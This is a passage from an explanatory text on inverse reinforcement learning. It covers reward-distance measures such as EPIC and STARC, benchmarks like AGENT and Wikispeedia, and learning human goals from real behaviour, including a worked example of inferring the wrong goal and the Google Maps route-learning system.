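A robot trained on either "Café" or "Café, but each move costs 1" would go to the café and stay there, so its behaviour wouldn't show which one it was trained on. The EPIC distance between them is 0.38 because they rank worse policies differently. Walking back and forth between the library and the café earns more than staying in the library under the first reward function, because half of the steps end in the café, but less under the second, because of the penalty for each move.

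### Whether impossible steps should count

EPIC ignores the rules of the environment. If a locked door makes a step impossible, the reward for that step still affects the distance between two reward functions. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, because someone may unlock the door later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward on steps absent from its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

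Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, instead define a family of distances that depend on the rules. One version replaces the reward for each action with:

c(s, a) = average over the possible next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γ · V(s′)]

Here, V(s) is the total discounted reward that a fixed policy, such as moving at random, would collect from state s. The average uses the real probabilities, so impossible outcomes have no effect. Dividing the result by its size removes the effect of scale, and the last step measures the ordinary distance between the two scaled results. In the two-room example, half that distance is 0, 0.38 and 1, the same as EPIC, because every step there is possible and has only one outcome.

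A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also limits how much a system can lose. Suppose the true reward function is R₁, and a system switches from one policy to another that the learned function rates at least as highly. Then, for some constant U that depends on the environment:

loss under R₁ ≤ U · (best possible total under R₁ − worst possible total) · distance

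Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form on the worst-case loss, so that loss is small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC has no such guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

These guarantees hold for the environment whose rules were used in the calculation, so they suit a designer who knows where the system will work but not one who worries that the environment may change, for example because a door opens. The distances are also hard to estimate in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the real distance is 0. Their estimate for a random reward function was 1.38, so the two were ranked correctly,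 but the numbers meant little on their own. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the data include only a few of the possible steps.

### A maze with a movable wall

Gleave and colleagues tested whether a small distance predicts good behaviour. In their simulated maze, a ball has to get round a wall to reach a target. They learned reward functions in four ways, trained new policies on each function, and scored those policies with the true reward, where closer to zero is better. They then moved the wall and trained new policies again. Adversarial IRL, the method in the last two rows, simultaneously learns a reward function and a policy that imitates the demonstrations.

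| Reward function | EPIC distance from the true reward | Imitating policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | none | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | none | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | none | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

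The imitating policies did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the reward functions learned alongside them did badly, even in the same maze. The learned rewards were presumably reasonable along the routes the imitator took but wrong elsewhere. A test that only measured how well the method reproduced the expert's behaviour would have missed this failure to learn what the expert wanted.

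Training a policy also adds noise to the test. With the wall moved, policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons did better than policies trained on the true reward, even though the learned reward can't be more accurate than the true one. Gleave and colleagues give this as one reason to compare reward functions directly, since a policy may do badly because of its training rather than its reward.

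EPIC distance can also miss an important difference between reward functions. One reward function in the test was identical to the true one except for a larger reward at a spot behind the wall. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when calculated from the expert's steps and 0.02 from random steps, but a new policy trained on it scored −30.4. The distance rose to 0.40 only with a mixture of expert and random steps, which visited more of the maze.

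Many recent studies test a learned reward only by training a new policy on it and measuring how well that policy performs. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) does this in standard simulated robot tasks. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) does it for its simpler tasks, but for two harder ones it checks whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. *IR³* (2026), which infers the reward behind a language model's training, measures how well the inferred reward correlates with the true one. It also trains a new model on the inferred reward, because a reward can match well on average and still be wrong where it most affects training. The new models achieved 96 to 99 per cent of the improvement from the original training.

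None of these distances can be calculated for a real person, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards that different methods learn and putting more trust in those that agree. But methods with the same prior may agree because they make the same mistake.

### AGENT, a test based on surprise

Human judgement is one substitute for the missing reward function. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, used it to build a benchmark of 8,400 short animations, based on experiments with infants. In each trial, a learner watches one or more videos of an agent, such as a cone or a cube, and then a test video in which the agent does something expected or something surprising. There are four scenarios:

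- **Goal preferences.** The agent has chosen one object over another. It would be surprising if it now chose the other one.
- **Action efficiency.** The agent has jumped over a wall to reach an object. If the wall is gone, it would be surprising if the agent still jumped.
- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent jumps while a screen hides part of its path. It would be surprising if the screen then fell and there was nothing behind it to jump over.
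- **Cost-reward trade-offs.** The agent has crossed a harder obstacle for one object than it would for another. It would be surprising if it chose the second object when both were available.

The learner rates how surprising each test video is. The videos come in pairs that share an introduction, one with an expected outcome and one with a surprising outcome. The learner's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the surprising video higher, so guessing scores 0.5. Shu and colleagues also asked 300 people to rate a quarter of the test trials from 0 to 100, with ten people rating each trial. The surprising video had the higher average rating in every pair, and a single person rated it higher 91 per cent of the time.

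The test compared two learners, BIPaCK and ToMnet-G. BIPaCK uses Bayesian inference with a built-in planner and physics simulator, and assumes that goals are objects. Its surprise rating is the average distance between the path it predicts and the one the agent takes. ToMnet-G is a neural network that learns to predict paths from the training videos. Both learners received the positions of everything in the scene directly.

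| Training | One person | BIPaCK | ToMnet-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types of trial | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Without the type of trial in the test | | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Without the scenario in the test | | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Results on individual types of trial suggest that the fully trained network does not match a person, despite appearing to. It was perfect on two types of preference trial in which the agent always avoided the more difficult obstacle, but scored only 0.57 on a type where both objects were equally easy to reach. It had learned to predict that agents avoid obstacles, but not what each agent wanted. When Shu and colleagues trained the network without the trials in which an agent passes through a solid wall, it ranked only 5 per cent of pairs of that type correctly, nearly always rating going through the wall as less surprising than going round it.

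These results support building in some knowledge of how agents plan, but they don't isolate the effect of a prior over goals. BIPaCK differs from the network in its planner, physics and inference method, as well as in its assumption that goals are objects. Measuring that assumption's contribution would require running BIPaCK with and without it.

### Observers and actors

Like the aliens in the maze experiments, the agents in the AGENT videos had no goals of their own. Shu and colleagues assigned them preferences at random and generated their paths with hand-written rules, so a high score shows that a learner shares people's expectations. This is useful because, as they point out, a machine that works with people has to predict human intuitions. But observers can be wrong about an actor, and a learner that made the same mistake would match them perfectly. Most observers, for example, would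 misjudge the person who walked west only because they had forgotten which end the library was at.

Most later benchmarks based on psychology have kept the comparison with what people expect. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark appeared in the same year as AGENT, and by 2022 a Bayesian learner had nearly solved it. That learner combines three kinds of surprise: a change in the goal it infers, a change in how efficient the agent seems, and an observation that is improbable under the whole model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to test each one separately, since a high combined score doesn't show which is needed. *SVBench* (2025) turns psychology experiments into prompts for video-generation models and scores the results with another AI model. *CoMMET* (2026) tests language models that accept images, with several rounds of questions about characters' mental states.

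Other benchmarks use recordings of real people. *EgoToM* (2025) gives models first-person videos and three possible answers to each question about the camera wearer's goal, beliefs or next actions. Most models got more than 80 per cent of the goal questions right when they had enough context, and people got close to 90 per cent. Both did worse on beliefs and next actions.

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a benchmark of 3,477 recordings from 348 participants, in which the goal behind each recording is known. People chose the right goal from a list 93 per cent of the time, and the best vision-language model 84 per cent. Because the right goal is always on the list, the test doesn't show whether a learner would propose it without the list. It does distinguish identifying the actor's goal from agreeing with human observers, since a learner that gave exactly the same answers as people would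 still get 7 per cent of the goals wrong.

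## What happens with real human behaviour

When a learner infers the wrong goal from a recording of a real person, it is usually hard to tell whether the error comes from its prior over goals or its behaviour model. The online game Wikispeedia largely avoids this problem because it assigns every player a goal.

### A game in which the goal is known

Wikispeedia players start at one randomly chosen Wikipedia article and try to reach another in as few clicks as possible, using only the links on each page. The single-goal prior is correct for these players as long as they play to win. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) used thousands of these games to test whether Bayesian IRL can infer the target article from a player's clicks.

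The learner saw the first part of a game and chose which of two pages was the real target. The researchers drew the other page at random from pages the same number of clicks away. Standard Bayesian IRL, with a reward of −1 per click and 20 for reaching the target, was right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This is a weak result, because the list had only two goals and always included the right one. Some errors are unavoidable, since an early click is often a sensible step towards either page. Cundy and Filan also thought the behaviour model was wrong. The Boltzmann formula treats every click as a separate decision, whereas people often head for a page they know well, such as "United States", and work out the rest from there.

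Their model therefore gives the player a set of options, which are ready-made plans for reaching particular pages. At each decision, the player chooses either a single link or an option, according to the Boltzmann formula. The learner sees only the clicks, so it adds up all the ways the player could have produced them:

P(clicks | target) = Σ P(clicks | sequence of options) · P(sequence of options | target)

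Suppose a player takes three clicks to reach "United Kingdom" and then heads for "Tea". Standard IRL counts each of the three clicks as separate evidence about the target. If the player was following a familiar route, only the decision to take that route depended on the target, so the three clicks should count as one piece of evidence.

Adding options raised the accuracy to 66 per cent. The model fitted best with about 150 options, and Cundy and Filan think it reasonable that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them. Without options, changing β made almost no difference to the fit, so a wrong estimate of how careless players are does not fully explain the poor fit.

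Even with the gain of four points, many errors remain. A method using hand-crafted features, based heavily on the text of the pages, did better than either version of IRL. Players presumably choose links by what the pages are about, and a map of the links doesn't contain that information. Cundy and Filan left out games in which players used the back button, because the model would have needed to remember earlier pages. People often go back when they regret a click, so these games probably include many of the mistakes that are hardest to interpret.

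In the warehouse study, a stop on the way was part of the worker's goal. But a Wikispeedia player passes through "United States" only because it is convenient, and a learner that allowed for subgoals but not for shortcuts could wrongly infer that the player wanted to go there. Cundy and Filan showed that such mistakes can be serious by simulating a taxi driver who took familiar but roundabout routes. The more trips standard Bayesian IRL was given, the lower the probability it assigned to the true reward function. After five trips that probability was below 0.03, compared with 0.55 for a version that also inferred which routes the driver knew.

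### How far ahead people look

Standard IRL also assumes that people take the whole future into account. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, replaced this assumption with several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. A neural network decides how much weight each planner gets in each situation:

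P(action | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) · P_h(action | s)

The number of steps over which a planner adds up rewards explicitly is h. The planner uses a learned estimate of any later rewards. Suppose a two-step planner near a car would wait with probability 0.8 and a ten-step planner with probability 0.3. If the network weights the two-step planner 0.7 and the ten-step planner 0.3, the model predicts that the person will wait with probability 0.65.

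Kim and colleagues used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what people did in situations not used in training. Behaviour cloning trains a network to copy people's actions without inferring a reward.

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
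| One fixed planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

For pedestrians, most of the improvement over standard adversarial IRL came from limiting the model's lookahead depth, although the fixed-depth version also dropped the shaping term that the standard method uses. For drivers, about half of the improvement came from letting the depth change within an episode. The version in the third row is the best comparison for testing whether foresight varies, because it has the same number of parameters as the full model.

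Behaviour cloning still predicted people's actions best. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time to a collision matched its score of 0.794. A learner can therefore predict most of these drivers' actions without knowing what they want.

The better planning model had less effect on the inferred reward than on the predictions. Its rewards had an average correlation of about 0.75 with those of standard adversarial IRL for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the correlations between repeated runs of a single method. This agreement doesn't show that either reward is right, but another result gives some support to the inferred reward. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing into ten kinds of situation, based on the person's position and how close the cars were. In all ten, the inferred reward was higher for stepping forward than for waiting, although in six of them people waited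 more often than they stepped forward. This fits people who want to cross but have to let cars pass, and the task did award points for moving forward. Behaviour cloning can't separate the wish to cross from the decision to wait.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the inferred depth was related to personal characteristics. Pedestrians whose depth varied less tended to report more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30. When they controlled for task scores, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant.

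### Doing a task and showing it

Bayesian IRL usually assumes that the person is simply trying to collect reward. Somebody who demonstrates a task for a learner may also be trying to make the goal clear. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who considers what an observer would conclude from each path and favours paths that lead to the right conclusion:

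P(path | goal, showing) = P(goal | path)^α / Σ P(goal | path′)^α

The sum runs over all the paths the teacher could take, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours paths that make the goal clear. P(goal | path) is the posterior of an observer who thinks the person is only doing the task. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the café. This observer would give the café a probability of 0.9 after seeing one route and 0.6 after seeing the other. A person who only wants coffee has no reason to prefer either route, but a teacher takes the clearer one with probability 0.60 if α is 1 and 0.88 if α is 5.

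In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goal squares. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right square, while the "showing" group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one approach to the square made the goal clearer than the other. The showing group took the clearer approach in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group, even though arriving at the square would have revealed the goal. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the showing group took more swerving paths to it, perhaps to make their final direction more obvious.

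The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour could be safe or carry a two-point penalty. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those simply doing the task took efficient routes to the finish, while those demonstrating it made detours over several kinds of safe tile and often stepped back and forth between them. On average, the demonstrators returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those doing the task.

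Ho and colleagues then gave these paths to a standard maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. The algorithm learned the true tile rewards better from people who were showing than from people who were only doing the task, even though its assumption was false for the first group.

The prior over rewards may have contributed to this. The researchers let the algorithm give a positive reward only to the finish tile. When people paced back and forth on orange tiles, the algorithm could therefore infer at most that orange was harmless, which was correct. Without this limit, it might have inferred that people enjoy standing on orange tiles, and a robot that maximised the learned reward might never have left them.

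### Demonstrations by programs and by people

Many researchers avoid such complications by testing their methods on demonstrations from trained programs. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, examined whether conclusions from such tests carry over to people. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Programs provided the demonstrations for eight tasks, and people provided them for the other two, which were opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand.

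In adversarial imitation, a network estimates D, the probability that a step came from the demonstrator and not the imitator. The imitator's reward depends on D. Two common formulas come from adversarial IRL (AIRL) and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL):

AIRL reward = ln D − ln(1 − D)

GAIL reward = −ln(1 − D)

The AIRL formula worked best with demonstrations from programs, and the GAIL formula with demonstrations from people. The formulas differ most on steps that a demonstrator would rarely take. If D is 0.001, the AIRL reward is −6.9 and the GAIL reward is 0.001. As D approaches zero, the AIRL penalty grows without limit, while the GAIL reward stays close to zero.

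Orsini and colleagues suspect that the unlimited penalty causes trouble because the imitator can't match people exactly. The demonstrators decided when they had finished, whereas the imitator always had to continue for 200 steps. People also pause to think, and in a state where somebody does so before reaching for the handle, the most common action is to do nothing.

Orsini and colleagues had only two human tasks, so they were cautious about generalizing, and later results support that caution. In Kim and colleagues' study, which also used human data, AIRL matched more of people's actions than GAIL (0.549 against 0.460 for pedestrians and 0.629 against 0.611 for drivers). The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Orsini and colleagues measured how well the imitator performed the task, while Kim and colleagues measured how closely it agreed with people. Still, it would be a mistake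 to assume that the GAIL formula is always better for human demonstrations.

### Scripts instead of goals

Some behaviour may be easier to predict without inferring a goal at all. An observer who doesn't know where a pedestrian is going can still predict that they will follow the familiar routine of waiting for a green light and then crossing. ROTE, the program-writing method from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, is meant for routines like this. Under each program, the learner gives the predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions. With six actions and ε = 0.1, the predicted action is 45 times as probable as any other, so programs that keep predicting the wrong action soon end up with little weight.

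The researchers wrote ten routines for a grid with coloured blocks, such as walking up to a wall and then back down, or carrying green blocks to a corner. Ten people acted out their own interpretations of these routines. The table shows how accurately each method predicted a series of future actions, using whichever of three language models worked best for that method. Choosing at random among the six actions would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

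| Method | Programs following the routines | People acting them out |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |
| Language model predicting actions directly | 34% | 18% |
| AutoToM, which infers goals and beliefs | 20% | 16% |

All three methods did worse with people, which supports Orsini and colleagues' warning about testing only on programs. ROTE predicted people's actions about twice as well as either of the other two methods. In a separate test, it was about as accurate as 25 human observers at predicting a person's next action, although the observers had also seen three earlier examples of behaviour.

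AutoToM did no better than guessing on the human data, and it scored zero with two of the three language models. This is weaker evidence against inferring goals than it appears, because such low scores suggest that these fairly small models had trouble running the method. The participants were also acting out routines described to them, most of which were simple patterns of movement. On tasks with a clearer goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, human observers still predicted people's actions much better than ROTE did.

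Scripts can also fail when the environment changes, as "walk west" would if builders closed the west end of the corridor. On the first morning after the closure, the script may still correctly predict what an inattentive coffee drinker does, but after that the goal is probably a better guide. The researchers tested whether ROTE's scripts transfer to new layouts, but they tested them on programs rather than people, so the results don't show how well scripts predict people who have to adapt.

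### Better predictions from the wrong goal

More data from people usually improves a learner's predictions, but the goal it infers can still be wrong. This is a particular risk with long-term plans, where people spend most of their time on things they don't value for their own sake.

Suppose a student finds revision tedious but spends 99 evenings in the library because she wants to pass an exam. On the hundredth evening, after the exam, she stays at home. One learning algorithm infers that she enjoys the library. Another infers that she wants to pass, but it overestimates how often students take an evening off. The table shows the probability each algorithm assigns to what she does.

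| Inferred goal | Each of the first 99 evenings | Last evening | Log-likelihood of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the library | 0.99 | 0.01 | −5.6 |
| Wants to pass, with a slightly wrong model of how students work | 0.90 | 0.90 | −10.5 |
| Wants to pass, with an accurate model | 0.99 | 0.99 | −1.0 |

If the accurate behaviour model isn't available, the evidence favours the wrong goal by about 140 to 1, rising to about 2.7 million to 1 after three terms of the same behaviour. The wrong goal predicts very badly on one evening in a hundred, but the right goal's predictions are slightly off every evening because its behaviour model is slightly wrong, and these small errors add up to more. Skalse and Abate prove that such errors can persist even with unlimited data.

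The mistake matters when circumstances change. If the university cancels the exam, an assistant that relies on the first learner will book the student a library seat for the evening, even though she would rather be at home. Because the assistant's earlier predictions were accurate, its owner would have no reason to expect this error.

Common sources of data make this problem worse. A website may record a student reading course notes every night but not the exam she passes or the job she gets as a result. Many datasets also contain short recordings of many people instead of a long recording of each one. From a single evening of data, a learning algorithm can't determine whether two people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan.

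Some habits are harder still to interpret, because even changes in the environment may not reveal the learner's mistake. Suppose a smoker sincerely wishes he didn't smoke, but keeps buying cigarettes when the price rises, when the nearest shop closes and when an effective treatment becomes available. A learner that infers he values smoking will predict every purchase correctly, but a person helping him might still decide not to offer him cigarettes.

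One could object that the smoker does want cigarettes, and is only mistaken about himself or disapproves of what he wants. On that view, the learner has inferred his preference correctly. The disagreement is about whether a person has to endorse a desire for it to count as a preference, and watching him buy more cigarettes can't resolve it.

### When good prediction is enough

A system with a limited job may not need to resolve such questions. The essay *What is narrow value learning?* distinguishes narrow value learning, which only tries to produce the behaviour people want in a particular domain, from ambitious value learning, which tries to find the underlying values by which people would judge any situation, including new ones. According to the essay, most IRL work has the narrow aim. Researchers hope that inferring a reward will let a system learn from fewer examples than copying actions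 would, and generalise a little further.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a route-planning system trained on 110 million real journeys over a road network with about 200 million states. The learner is given each journey's destination, so it only has to infer what people care about on the way, such as travel time, distance and the type of road. It assumes that everyone in a region shares one reward function, with a different destination for each journey.

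Assuming that one reward function applies to every destination makes the problem much smaller. A policy that copied drivers' turns would need different probabilities at each junction for every possible destination. The shared function needs only one value for each step through the road network, and a fast search can then find the route with the highest total. Google can calculate these values in advance.

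The table shows how often the recommended route matched the person's route exactly. The researchers had data on two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, only for some regions.

| Method | Drivers, nine test cities | Two-wheelers, nine test cities | Drivers worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| Learned reward | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

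The relative improvement over the hand-tuned system is about 16 per cent worldwide. A shared reward can therefore be very useful, even though it ignores differences between individual drivers. But accuracy fell when the researchers used a reward function from one region in another, so drivers' preferences, or the quality of the map data, must differ from place to place.

About half of the recommended routes still didn't exactly match the ones drivers took. Some drivers probably have different preferences from their neighbours, and the researchers suggest personalised rewards as a next step. Others may have missed a turn or chosen between two equally good roads. The data also came from people using a navigation app, who may have taken a road because the app suggested it. If so, the learner's evidence about what drivers want partly reflects the app's earlier recommendations.

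The researchers also varied the planning model, and their best version assumes that drivers choose with some randomness for the first ten steps and then follow the best route to the destination. This resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that limited foresight describes people better, but here the gain was small: in the nine cities, the ten-step model matched 50.3 per cent of drivers' routes, compared with 50.1 per cent for a model with no limit. Replacing a simple weighted sum of road features with a more flexible reward function raised the ten-step model's accuracy much more, from 45.5 to 50.3 per cent.

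That flexibility comes partly from giving every stretch of road its own adjustable reward, with an L1 penalty on these adjustments. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate never closes and drivers used the road anyway. The learner therefore gave that stretch a large positive reward, which cancelled the penalty for using a private road. This reward is wrong as a description of what people want, since drivers don't go that way for the sake of passing the gate, but it is the right correction for recommending routes. If somebody started closing the gate, the extra reward would keep sending drivers towards it until the system learned from new journeys or someone corrected the map.
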